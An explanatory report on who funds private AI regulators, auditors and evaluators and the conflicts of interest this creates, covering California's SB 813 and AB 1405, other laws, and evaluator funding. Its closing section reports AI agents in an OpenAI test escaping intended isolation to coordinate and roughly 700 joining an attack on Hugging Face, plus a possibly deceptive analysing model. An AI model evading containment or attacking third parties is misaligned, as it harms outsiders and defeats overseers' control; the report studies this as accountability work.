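# Who pays private regulators of AI, and whether payment by the regulated company creates a conflict of interest

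## How a regulatory market works and where the money flows

A regulatory market is a proposed system for overseeing an industry through private regulators. The government decides what results companies must achieve and licenses several private organisations to make sure they achieve them. Every company in the industry must buy the services of one of these organisations. The private regulators, which may be businesses or nonprofits, write the detailed technical requirements, test whether their clients meet them, and penalise clients that don't.

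Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist now at Johns Hopkins University, set out a general version of the idea in a 2017 book. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020), a preprint first circulated in December 2019, applied it to AI. Jack Clark worked at OpenAI at the time and later co-founded Anthropic, another leading AI developer. The current version of the argument is a law-journal article, *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026). Lawmakers have taken up a closely related idea, the independent verification organisation (IVO). California adopted a framework for such bodies in September 2026 (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026).

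In the Hadfield and Clark design, a developer (a company that builds AI systems) chooses and pays its private regulator. Critics say this gives the regulator a reason to be lenient with the developer. Hadfield and Clark are well aware of this objection and think government can manage the problem.

### From government goal to private test

The proposal responds to two problems that Hadfield and Clark call the technical deficit and the democratic deficit. The technical deficit is that legislatures and agencies cannot turn a goal such as "safe AI" into workable technical requirements as fast as AI changes, partly because the companies hold most of the relevant knowledge. The usual remedy is to let industry standards bodies fill in the detail, which creates the democratic deficit because people who are not accountable to voters then decide how much risk the public should bear. Standards bodies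 often don't supply the detail either. Under the main international management standard for AI, for example, a business adopts objectives such as fairness and then works out for itself what fairness requires.

In a regulatory market, government chooses the goals and licenses private regulators to achieve them. A goal can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as public confidence in road safety. To get a licence, a regulator must show that its methods achieve these goals. Government licenses more than one regulator in each field, and each developer must sign a contract with one of them but may later switch to another. The private regulator's authority comes from that contract and from government permission to collect fines and impose requirements. According to *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026), a company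 in good standing with its licensed regulator is also in good standing with the government, and a company without a licensed regulator faces penalties.

The government then audits the regulators by checking outcomes among their clients. In banking, for example, officials could sample transactions from all the banks that use a given regulator and see how much money laundering got through. If the results were poor, the government could add conditions to the regulator's licence, suspend it or revoke it.

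Hadfield and Clark work through one AI case, the risk that someone uses a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence) to make a biological weapon. Developers would buy red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to see whether they can make it give dangerous help. Government would first announce when it expected to license red-teaming companies and the date by which every frontier developer must have a "fee-based contract" with one. It would then appoint a group of experts to judge the applicants. Nobody yet knows how to measure this risk well, so the first licensing test would be a broad principle. A red-teaming company's methods must warrant high confidence that a model is not vulnerable to state-of-the-art attempts to use it to help non-state actors produce listed bioterror toxins. The experts would decide what counts as high confidence, re-examine licensees often in the early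 years, and add firmer criteria or metrics as the science improved.

### Why Hadfield and Clark want developers to pay

The reason for creating a market is to attract private money to AI regulation. Investors put billions into making AI more capable and very little into tools for governing it. Hadfield and Clark doubt that public budgets can close the gap. They argue that even if agencies could hire top engineers, a government job would not give those engineers the incentives or support to invent new regulatory technology, such as automated systems that search for a model's weaknesses. A law requiring every developer to buy regulation would create customers for such inventions. Venture capitalists could then invest in several competing approaches, and nonprofits could raise larger donations or become businesses.

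The same revenue should attract people from AI companies, whose employees have much of the expertise on AI risk. Clark and Hadfield want some of those employees to leave and found regulators. In the preprint, they even imagined OpenAI's own safety and policy team becoming a start-up that sold regulatory services to AI companies. This would give regulators knowledge they need, but it would also leave them checking their former colleagues. Clark and Hadfield themselves list overlapping professional networks among the ways an industry gains influence over its overseers.

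Their other reason is that funding would be more stable. An agency funded by appropriations can end up with too few inspectors, which they see as part of what went wrong with federal oversight of Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes. Under their proposal, at least some of the cost of oversight would be "priced in the market" as a fee, and that funding would no longer depend on an annual political fight.

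Private regulators raise their starting capital from investors and donors and collect fees from developers. Taxpayers fund the government body that licenses and audits the regulators.

### Four questions about any paid checker

An assessor is whoever does the checking, whether a regulator, an auditor or a rating agency. "The company pays its assessor" can describe quite different arrangements, and four questions distinguish them.

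- **Who pays?** In the Hadfield and Clark design, the developer does.
- **Who selects?** Again the developer, from the list of licensed regulators. Selection includes the power to keep or replace the assessor later.
- **Who sets the price?** The developer and the regulator agree it between them, under pressure from competing offers.
- **Who checks the checker?** Government, through licensing and audits, with some help from rival regulators.

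Who pays a regulator can be decided separately from who chooses or oversees it. Clark and Hadfield describe how lawyers in England and Wales pay fees to the bodies that regulate them, but under a 2007 statute a public board oversees those bodies and has authority over the fees. A law could likewise make AI developers pay while a public agency assigned each one its regulator. Paying would then give a developer much less leverage over its regulator, because it could not switch to another one.

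### Competing on cost but not on quality

Hadfield and Clark argue that regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on quality, meaning how well a regulator achieves the public goal. To get a licence to sell its services, a regulator would have to show that it meets the government's outcomes. This is supposed to keep competition from weakening regulation, because every regulator a developer could choose would be good enough, even the cheapest or least disruptive. In one of the preprint's examples, a regulator that protects drones against manipulated images could win clients by inventing a way to train the drones' software that is cheaper or reduces their performance less, provided the drones still withstood the attacks.

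This works to the extent that government can measure the outcome, which varies greatly between fields. Car accidents are frequent enough that officials can use statistics to identify a regulator whose clients crash too often. Biological attacks are rare and catastrophic, so officials can't wait for a few of them to find out which red-teaming company was careless. They have to judge the quality of the testing itself, which brings back some of the technical difficulty that the market was meant to remove. In the bioweapon example, the licence can ensure good testing only to the extent that the expert group can recognise it.

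A cheap regulator and a lenient one can look much alike to a client, because both ask for fewer tests and fewer changes to the product. Hadfield counts the incentive to produce "less burdensome regulation" as an essential benefit of private regulators. Lighter regulation is a benefit when the requirements it removes served no purpose, but a developer shopping for a light burden has no particular reason to care whether they did.

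*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) examines this problem in a mathematical model of the proposal. It assumes that government cannot directly tell which regulators invest in good testing, which costs more. Without some further government incentive, regulators in the model choose not to invest in it, even where the benefit to society would justify the cost. This assumption is more pessimistic than that of Hadfield and Clark, who expect government to examine regulators before licensing them and to keep examining them afterwards. The model still shows that their claim depends on how much those examinations reveal about the quality of testing. If they reveal little, regulators competing on cost will also lower the quality of their testing.

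### Conflict of interest and capture

The basic worry is that a regulator has a reason to please a company that can replace it. Suppose a red-teaming company acting as a regulator finds that a client's new model gives real help with a pathogen, and the client has to delay the launch by three months. The client may comply and then sign with a different regulator the following year. The strict regulator would then lose a customer without anyone taking a bribe or breaking a rule, and its competitors would see that strictness can lose them business.

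A person has a conflict of interest when their duty conflicts with their own advantage, whether or not they give in to it. This may lead to capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees. R Street, a US think tank, describes capture as industry steering regulation to its own advantage. Capture has many causes besides fees, and public agencies are also open to it through lobbying, campaign money, and their dependence on companies for information. National Magazine's *A new model for regulating AI* pointed out soon after the preprint appeared that private regulation adds the regulator's interest in keeping the client's business.

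The two sides of the argument apply the phrase "conflict of interest" to different arrangements. In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield and Freedman apply it to self-regulation, where the company is its own regulator, and propose licensed outside regulators as the remedy. (Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes IVOs.) AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* applies it to outside regulators that the developer picks, and recommends compulsory liability insurance instead. The two positions are compatible, because a regulator that a developer hires can be more independent than the developer's own staff and still less independent than one that somebody else assigns.

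### The authors' answer

Hadfield and Clark warn that private regulators that want to sell to AI companies may "collaborate with those companies to cheat on government goals". Their proposal relies on government to monitor each regulator's results and threaten the licences of those that skimp on performance to win business. Having several regulators is meant to make this threat credible, because clients of a suspended regulator could switch to another. Hadfield and Clark also expect regulators to watch one another, because a regulator losing clients to one that cheats would gain by exposing it.

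Hadfield argues that a private regulator wants to please clients and increase its market share, but that this incentive is limited because its market share drops to zero if government finds that it has failed. She concludes that capture is probably no more likely than with public regulators, and may well be less likely, because private regulators can pay for expertise and do not depend on politicians for their budgets.

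How well the threat of losing a licence deters leniency depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose leniency would bring a regulator an extra $10 million before anyone noticed, and its licence is worth $100 million. The threat then deters a regulator that cares only about money if the chance of losing the licence is above one in ten. The chance would easily be that high under a vigilant government, but it might not be under an agency that has never revoked a licence. Hadfield accepts this, writing that the integrity of the model rests entirely on government's capacity to regulate the regulators. She compares private regulators with public agencies by reasoning about their incentives, and gives no measured rates of capture for either.

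Relying on rival regulators to report cheating seems to be the weaker safeguard. A rival will often lack access to the confidential tests that would prove it. Rivals also sell to the same developers, who may not want to hire a firm known for reporting leniency. Hadfield and Clark concede that regulators might collude instead of competing.

Clark co-founded Anthropic and still helps to lead it, and under such a system Anthropic would choose and pay its own regulator. This conflict of interest doesn't refute the argument, much of which Hadfield made before she wrote with Clark and has since restated alone. But it is a reason to want outside evidence for their claim that clients would not corrupt their regulators.

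### What has to be true for it to work

Hadfield and Clark's first condition for their proposal is a large enough market. They say that a competitive market of regulators will be hard to sustain if only two or three companies develop a particular kind of AI, because each regulator needs several clients and needs to be at risk of losing some. Frontier AI, the subject of their worked example, comes close to this case because few companies build the most capable models. A regulator with three clients would lose a large part of its income if one left, which strengthens its motive to please them. The proposal is also meant to let government watch five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies, but this advantage shrinks when there are only a handful of developers to watch. Hadfield and Clark hope that regulators licensed in many countries would find enough business, but that helps less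 if the same few developers supply every country.

Clients must also be able to switch regulators easily. In the English legal market, they often can't. Clark and Hadfield report that it has nine approved regulators, each largely tied to a professional title such as solicitor or barrister, and a lawyer who wants a different regulator may have to retrain. The regulators therefore face little competition and still regulate much as they did before. Clark and Hadfield propose making it easier to leave, for example by requiring a regulator to hand over a client's test results to its successor. In AI, easy switching pushes regulators to become cheaper and better, but it also makes a developer's threat to leave a strict regulator more credible.

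The last condition is a government with the money and the will to police the regulators. Hadfield and Clark say that their model cannot supply political will where it is missing, and that agencies will still need their own technical experts. Developers' fees would spare the public budget much of the cost of routine testing, but public money would still have to pay for the audits meant to keep that testing honest. The audits would therefore remain exposed to the budget politics that the fees were meant to avoid. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Can a market-based regulatory framework help govern AI?* reports that 33 experts met in Toronto in April 2024 to plan how such a market might start, and found that government capacity and the licensing systems were among the main things still undeveloped.

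## Who pays and who chooses under AI laws and bills

Under California's new framework for IVOs, as in the Hadfield and Clark design, a state agency will approve private assessors, which AI developers can then choose and pay. Hadfield and Clark would require developers to have an assessor, but California does not. Illinois legislators and some members of Congress want to require outside assessment for the largest developers, and EU law requires it for certain products. Almost all of these laws and bills leave the choice of assessor to the company, and most contain little about the fee.

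### How SB 813 lost its liability shield

SB 813, the bill that created California's framework, went through several very different versions. Its author was state senator Jerry McNerney, and its sponsor (the outside group that proposed and promoted it) was Fathom. Under the March 2025 version, the state Attorney General would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", an earlier name for bodies much like IVOs, to certify AI models and applications. If a certified product injured someone or damaged property, the companies responsible could have used the certificate as a defence against any claim except one of intentional misconduct.

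The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a staff analysis of that version, gives the example of a company that runs self-driving vehicles on certified software, notices serious safety problems, and puts the vehicles on the road anyway. One of them kills a pedestrian. Under the bill, the family could not hold either the company or the software's developer liable, and the only penalty was that the certifier might lose its designation.

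The analysis warned that certifiers would face "an inherent conflict of interest", because competing for clients would give them a reason to lower their standards. The bill had few safeguards against this. The Attorney General had to designate at least one certifier and could not modify applicants' plans. Certifiers were to audit and report on their own independence from the industry, including their sources of funding. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to become a certifier itself and estimated that only a handful of organisations were qualified, so it might have become one of the few certifiers under the bill.

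The strength of the legal shield made the conflict worse, because a developer that feared expensive lawsuits would pay a lot for a certificate that blocked them and would have a strong reason to avoid any certifier likely to refuse one. In April 2025 McNerney agreed to weaken the shield to a rebuttable presumption, so a court would assume the developer had taken due care until someone produced evidence that it had not. He also agreed to have the Attorney General write conflict-of-interest rules that would make certifiers disclose their donors and their revenue from certification.

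Later amendments removed the presumption, as shown in the versions of the bill collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). By the summer of 2026, the bill would have created a seven-member state commission to write AI safety standards, but an amendment in late August removed the commission too.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the cut-down bill on 9 September 2026. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how organisations can apply to become IVOs, what they must show, and how they can lose the designation. No company has to use an IVO. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Such an audit might help a developer in court, but much less than a certificate would have under the 2025 version.

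Making the system voluntary reduces the temptation to shop for a lenient assessor, since a pass is worth less, but it also gives developers another way to put pressure on a strict one. In the Hadfield and Clark design, a company that dislikes its regulator has to find another with a licence, while in California it can go without. The California law also does not require anyone to publish what an IVO finds, so a developer could commission an assessment and keep a bad result to itself.

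### The payment rule

The enacted law expressly allows an IVO to "accept payment from a party being assessed at reasonable market rates", which is the arrangement that critics of private regulation worry about. The law bans contingent fees, meaning that neither the fee nor its size may depend on what the IVO finds.

The law gives the agency no power to assign an IVO to a developer or to set the fee, so the developer and the IVO arrange both themselves. The words "reasonable market rates" limit the fee somewhat, because a developer could not easily hide a reward for leniency in a fee ten times the normal rate. The limit will be hard to apply at first because too few organisations sell this work to establish a normal rate.

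For less than a week in August 2026, a stricter version of the bill, available on CalMatters, defined an IVO as a body without "any financial, operational, or management dependence" on the party it assesses. The final amendment dropped the word "financial" and added the sentence that permits payment at market rates, so the enacted law bars only operational and management dependence.

This change probably fixed a drafting problem. An IVO funded by developers' fees depends on them financially, so a court could have read the old wording as disqualifying any IVO that charged its clients. But the old wording would surely also have disqualified an IVO that earned 80% of its income from one developer, and nothing in the enacted text automatically does.

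When the agency writes its criteria, it must consider whether applicants ensure that their financial relationships do not affect their judgment, and it could interpret this as a limit on the share of income from any one client. Each IVO must also send the agency and the legislature an annual report describing relevant changes in its funding, although it may redact trade secrets. Officials could use these reports to spot an IVO that was becoming dependent on one developer. Earlier versions of the bill would have let the state charge IVOs for the cost of overseeing them, but the enacted version does not, so the state will have to pay for oversight from elsewhere in its budget.

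### What a ban on contingent fees leaves in place

A ban on contingent fees stops a developer from making an assessor's fee depend on a pass, but the assessor can still fear that the developer won't hire it again after a failing result.

Suppose a developer pays an IVO $2 million a year for an assessment that costs $1.5 million to carry out. If the developer had to pay only for a pass, a failing grade would immediately cost the IVO $2 million. Under the ban, the IVO gets its $2 million whatever it finds. But suppose it also expects $2 million in profit from four more years of work for this client, and thinks a failing grade would raise the chance of losing the client from 10% to 60%. A failing grade would then cost it $1 million in expected future profit. The ban doesn't apply to this loss because the contract doesn't tie payment to the result.

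The ban is still worth having because a contingent fee gives every assessor, even one with plenty of other clients, a large and immediate interest in a pass. The fear of losing a client is weaker for an IVO that can easily replace the business. It would also be weaker if the developer had to sign a multi-year contract that it could not end early, but SB 813 does not require this.

Developers can also influence an assessment by deciding what it covers. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes an evaluator that agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers may then mistake for approval of the whole system. (Avani Desai's company, Schellman, sells AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules on who can provide them.) This could happen even with an honest evaluator on a fixed fee, because the developer can choose the bidder that asks to examine the least before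 any testing starts.

### California's registry of AI auditors

Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. According to CIO Dive, companies in California could already choose to have their AI independently tested. AB 1405 regulates the people who sell one kind of independent test, an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. From 1 January 2029, anyone who wants to sell or conduct such an audit must first register with the Government Operations Agency.

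The enacted rules in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bar a registered auditor from auditing a company if the auditor has a financial, business or employment interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. "Reasonable compensation" for the audit does not by itself count as such an interest. The California Senate Judiciary Committee described a similar exception in the 2025 version, which barred auditors from having any financial interest in the audited company apart from their pay for the audit. Under both versions, an auditor could rely on a client's fees but could not own shares in the client.

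Unlike SB 813, AB 1405 doesn't explicitly ban contingent fees. Its general rule on independence would probably prohibit them, since few people would call an auditor independent if it were paid only when the company passed.

The law also bars an auditor from evaluating a system or process that it materially helped to design or operate for the client. A firm therefore cannot sell a developer a set of safety controls and then certify them, but the rule does not stop it from selling the developer unrelated services and hoping that a friendly audit will bring in more of that business.

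The rules on jobs became weaker as the bill progressed. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The enacted law bars the people doing the audit from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in it. It is stricter about movement in the other direction. An auditor may not assign someone to a client's audit if, in the previous 12 months, that person was the client's employee and had material responsibility for the audit's subject matter. Many auditors will probably have worked for an AI company or hope to, and the hope of a job could influence an individual even at a firm that doesn't need the client's fees.

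The agency will take reports of misconduct from the public, and auditors may not punish employees who report them to the authorities. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration after a chance to correct or contest the problem. AB 1405 treats licensed accountants differently, however, as meeting its independence rules if they follow their own profession's standards, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them. For accountants, the state is therefore relying on a profession whose clients have long chosen and paid its members.

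Auditors pay registration fees into a fund for running the registry, but the agency can spend the money only when the legislature appropriates it. Legislators can therefore still withhold the money, whereas Hadfield and Clark hoped that private fees would free oversight from the annual budget fight.

### What the trade groups objected to

The main trade groups opposed SB 813, but mostly for reasons other than who would pay. The Business Software Alliance (BSA), whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, wrote to McNerney on 25 August 2026, before the final amendment. Its letter, *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), called the framework premature because the legislature had not decided which uses of AI needed outside checking or what an audit should examine. BSA also objected that an IVO would not need minimum experience, recognised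 accreditation or independent validation of its methods. A state designation could then lend credibility to organisations of very uneven quality.

This second objection bears directly on the conflict of interest, because a developer could then choose a lenient IVO with the same official status as a strict one. BSA wanted the state to rely on accreditation under international standards, and on risk-management programmes and impact assessments that companies carry out themselves. That would not solve the problem, because a company that assesses itself has a more direct conflict of interest than an outsider it pays.

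BSA also feared that voluntary audits would become compulsory in practice. If courts consider whether a company had an audit, companies may buy one in case somebody sues them. BSA asked for a clause stating that a company's decision not to use an IVO could not by itself establish fault. The enacted law lacks that clause, although it states that failure to comply with a standard does not alone create liability.

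The California Chamber of Commerce complained in 2025 that the Attorney General's office lacked the technical knowledge to approve certifiers, and that SB 813 shut industry out of the certifying organisations. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), a staff analysis from July, reports the Chamber's later argument that seven commissioners could not know enough to set standards for health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI, whereas established standards bodies bring together thousands of experts. In a joint letter on AB 1405, the Chamber and three other trade associations said that the supply of AI auditors was "virtually non-existent" and that auditors lacked common procedures and rules of professional conduct.

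McNerney replied that independent experts could adapt standards to a changing technology without "endless red tape" for developers. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* makes the sponsor's case at more length. Fathom argues that government cannot keep up with AI and people cannot trust companies to assess themselves, so public officials should set the outcomes and licensed experts should check whether companies achieve them. This only partly answers the objection that the state lacks expertise, because the state needs some expertise to know which experts to license.

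The amendments responded more directly to the trade groups by removing the commission, a change BSA welcomed. In its place, the agency must convene working groups, including AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, to help identify standards and develop the criteria for IVOs. These groups give the agency knowledge it would otherwise lack, but they also give developers a say in the rules for the organisations that will assess them.

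### Other states and Congress

Two other states have taken up the IVO model more tentatively. Fathom reports that Virginia ordered a formal study of it in April 2026 and that Connecticut authorised a voluntary pilot the following month. Connecticut will set the safety outcomes, and independent experts will verify whether products meet them. Participating companies get a signal of trust that they can use in the market.

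Illinois legislators went further in May 2026 by passing SB 315. The bill requires developers of large frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they comply with the state's safety requirements. According to the California Assembly analysis, the auditor must have access to all the materials it reasonably needs, and its report must disclose how it manages conflicts of interest and whether anyone who did the work had one. State officials can read the reports, and developers must publish high-level summaries. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill.

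Developers in Illinois still hire their own auditors, but they must be audited and cannot keep the results entirely private. These rules address two of the gaps in California's law. Requiring auditors to disclose conflicts is a weaker protection, because officials who learn of a conflict still need a way to act on it.

In June 2026 US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Its provisions on independent verification come closer to the Hadfield and Clark design than any of the state laws do. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license IVOs and write their conflict-of-interest rules. Large frontier developers would have to retain a licensed IVO twice a year and give it unredacted documents. The Center would receive the results and could suspend or revoke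 an IVO's licence.

Fathom adds that an IVO would have to notify the US Attorney General if it found that a system posed an imminent threat, and that prosecutors could then ask a court to intervene. This legal duty to report its own client should make leniency riskier for an IVO, since it would break the law by keeping quiet about such a threat. The duty would not help much with an IVO that avoided finding threats by testing too little.

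Fathom, the leading promoter of IVOs, now supports competition between private regulators less fully than Hadfield and Clark do. It thinks assessment should be compulsory where the risk is catastrophic, as with biological weapons or loss of control over AI, but writes that a competitive marketplace "fits the voluntary tier more naturally than the mandatory one". Fathom therefore has doubts about competition in the case of biological weapons, which Hadfield and Clark chose as their worked example of competing private regulators. Fathom also criticises an OpenAI proposal under which developers would hire their own auditors, with no government licensing and no protection for the auditors' financial independence.

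The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would use government evaluators instead of hired assessors. A developer could not threaten to replace the government evaluators, but they would still be open to the other kinds of capture that affect public agencies.

### Notified bodies in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, relies on assessors called notified bodies. Many are private companies, and a national authority must approve each one and can withdraw its approval. They check only some of the systems that the Act classes as high-risk. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, assesses its own product. Notified bodies mainly assess some biometric systems, such as those that identify people from their faces, and AI in products like medical devices that already needed outside certification.

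The company that makes the system can choose any notified body and pays its fee. The Act requires lower fees for small companies but otherwise does not set prices. A company must declare that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body, which stops it from commissioning several assessments at once and using the most favorable. The company can still find out in advance which body has the most lenient reputation and apply there.

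The EU lets companies choose who assesses their commercial products, but not who assesses biometric systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use. If one of those systems needs outside assessment, a public authority does it.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have different obligations, and can sign a voluntary code of practice as a way of meeting them. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to test their models for large-scale risks and to have qualified, independent outside evaluators test them too. They can skip the outside testing if a model is at least as safe as a comparable one already assessed, or if they searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none. The developer searches for and appoints the evaluator. The second exception may come up often while qualified evaluators are scarce, and a developer that doesn't want outside testing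 has little reason to search hard.

### Anthropic's framework and the White House accord

In June 2026, Anthropic published a proposal for binding rules, which the Assembly analysis quotes at length. The proposal would require developers of advanced AI to regularly engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. The evaluator could have no financial interest in the developer, and the people conducting the review could have no major conflicts of interest. The evaluator would see the developer's unredacted risk report and publish its own review, including any disagreement with the developer's main claims. It would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise generally publish what it liked, including complaints about how the developer had treated it.

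Anthropic also proposed that government fund the evaluators, or arrange pooled funding, so that they could remain "financially independent of any given developer". Anthropic therefore treats dependence on a client's fees as a threat to independence in itself, which neither California law does. But the developer would still choose the evaluator and could drop one it found too critical. Fathom notes that the framework includes safeguards against shopping for lenient evaluators. The duty to publish should also help, because other experts could see if an evaluator had been too generous.

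The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has much looser terms. President Trump and six AI companies signed it (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). It is voluntary, and is described as "morally binding" in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), an ANI news agency report. The companies agreed to internal controls and monitoring, independent audits and oversight by their boards, and the accord leaves room for later federal legislation. Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

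Desai notes that the accord does not define who is qualified to carry out the audits, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour. A committee of independent board members is supposed to oversee the findings and the company's response, which may stop managers from hiding an unfavourable report but does less to ensure that the auditor reports problems in the first place. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves", which seems a fair description of how the auditor is chosen.

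### The arrangements compared

| Law or proposal | Who pays? | Who selects? | Who sets the price? | Who checks the checker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 (enacted, voluntary) | The developer | The developer | The two parties, at "reasonable market rates" | A state agency, which grants and can end designation |
| California AB 1405 (enacted, registration compulsory for auditors) | The audited company | The audited company | The two parties, within reason | The same agency, or the accountancy board for accountants |
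| Illinois SB 315 (passed by legislators, compulsory) | The developer | The developer | The two parties | State officials, who can read the reports |
| Great American AI Act (federal draft, compulsory) | The developer | The developer, among licensed IVOs | The two parties | A federal centre, which can revoke licences |
| EU AI Act (compulsory for some systems) | The company that makes the system | That company, except for some public uses | The two parties, with lower fees for small companies | National authorities |
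| Anthropic's framework (proposal, compulsory) | Government or a pooled fund, if adopted | The developer | Not settled | Possibly a licensing system |
| White House accord (voluntary) | The developer, by implication | The developer | The two parties | No outside body with defined standards |

Anthropic's proposal is the only one in the table that would stop assessors from depending on fees from the developer they assess, but it still lets the developer choose the assessor. The EU's exception for police and immigration systems does the reverse, by taking that choice away from the company. Most of the legislators' conflict-of-interest rules cover shareholdings, jobs and contingent fees. None of the rules described here limits a developer's freedom to replace an assessor after a critical report.

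## How AI evaluators are funded now

Most of the American rules have not taken effect. Illinois's bill, for example, became law in July 2026, but the audits it requires do not begin until 2028. For now, the companies that build the most capable models largely decide whether outsiders test those models before release.

Outside organizations that assess AI models usually call themselves evaluators. Some charge developers a fee, while others rely on donations but use the developers' models for free. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that the developer controls the terms either way, because it has either hired the evaluator or chosen to give it access. All four belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they have a professional interest in the subject. Anyone can test a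 model that is already on sale, but only the developer can provide access to an unreleased model, internal records or staff.

### Fees, donations and investors

Apollo Research is an evaluator best known for testing whether AI models deceive people. According to Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it generally asks clients to pay a fair market price. Apollo argues that evaluation should grow into an industry that people earn a living from, like older industries, at least until someone finds a better mechanism. It refuses contingent fees, and it refuses grants and investments from any organisation it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in an organisation do not take part in evaluating it.

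These rules stop a developer from rewarding Apollo outside a contract, but the developer can still reward it with another contract. The published rules don't limit how much of Apollo's income can come from one developer.

METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers might lose control of their AI systems, takes no fees from developers. METR lists donors including the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. Some government money comes in too. The UK's AI Security Institute is among its supporters, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it also turns down donations made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction. But it does accept "significant free tokens". (Tokens are the small units of text by which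 developers charge for the use of their models.)

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) has a looser policy on donations. Miles Brundage founded it after seven years at OpenAI. It campaigns for outside audits of frontier developers and works on standards for those audits, but does not audit anyone. Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for its first two years. Some of the money came from current and former employees of frontier developers, though not from executives. Brundage said that these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability.

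An employee's gift is less of a problem for AVERI than it would be for METR, because AVERI doesn't judge any particular company. But its donors have an interest in more audits. They include Fathom, which sponsored SB 813 and once hoped to certify AI systems itself, and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that writes standards for auditors to use.

Some commercial evaluators have other financial ties to AI developers. Goodfire, a start-up that studies the inner workings of AI models, raised money from investors including Anthropic in April 2025. In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its outside assessors (Bak-Coleman 2026, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*). If Anthropic still owns its shares, Goodfire is assessing a competitor of one of its investors, which might tempt it to be too harsh. Anthropic worked with the consulting firm Accenture to set up an evaluation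 practice. The two companies were already partners in selling services based on Anthropic's models to large companies, so Accenture could lose much more than the assessment fee if it gave a severe assessment.

Evaluators that charge fees can still limit a client's influence on the result. UMass Chan Medical School charges applicants for assessments of clinical AI. According to its *Independence and Safeguards*, assessors set the test scenarios and scoring criteria before they look at any of the system's answers. The applicant can correct factual errors but has no control over the ratings. Setting the criteria early makes it harder to lower the pass mark for a valued client, although the assessors could still choose an easy test.

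Evaluators funded by donations don't depend on fees from the companies they evaluate, but donations may not pay for enough testing. Tech Policy Press published an argument that philanthropy is too small and unpredictable to support the field, and that developers should pay into a common fund instead.

### OpenAI's $400,000 of free credits

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents in an OpenAI hacking test found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. At the end of the month, OpenAI agreed to an outside inquiry. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR published their findings on 26 August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*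 (2026).

OpenAI paid METR no fee but gave it free credits for its models, and METR estimates that it used about $400,000 worth. METR had roughly 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions, many of them millions of tokens long, and used an OpenAI model to read most of this material. The same model had run about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR warned that the model made errors and that METR could not rule out deliberate deception in some of the analysis.

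Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, described the inquiry as running on free credits from OpenAI, while METR states in its own report that it took no payment. Both accounts are correct. The credits were less tempting than cash, because METR could not use them for salaries or save them for a bad year. The $400,000 is presumably what a customer would have paid for them, and providing the service probably cost OpenAI less. But METR says that it could not have done a similar inquiry in the time available without help from AI. Without the credits, it would have had to pay for that help from donations or do less.

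An incident at METR gives some idea of how much free model usage it receives. According to The Stack, a METR researcher accidentally exposed an account key in March 2026, and outsiders used $600,000 worth of credits before anyone caught them. METR said it did not notice the activity because its access to the models was free.

OpenAI also gave METR access that an ordinary customer could not have bought. METR saw the agents' unedited reasoning, spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers, and used a version of the model with certain security restrictions removed. OpenAI raised METR's usage limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. These are all payments in kind, meaning goods or services given in place of money. Early access to an unreleased model is another common one.

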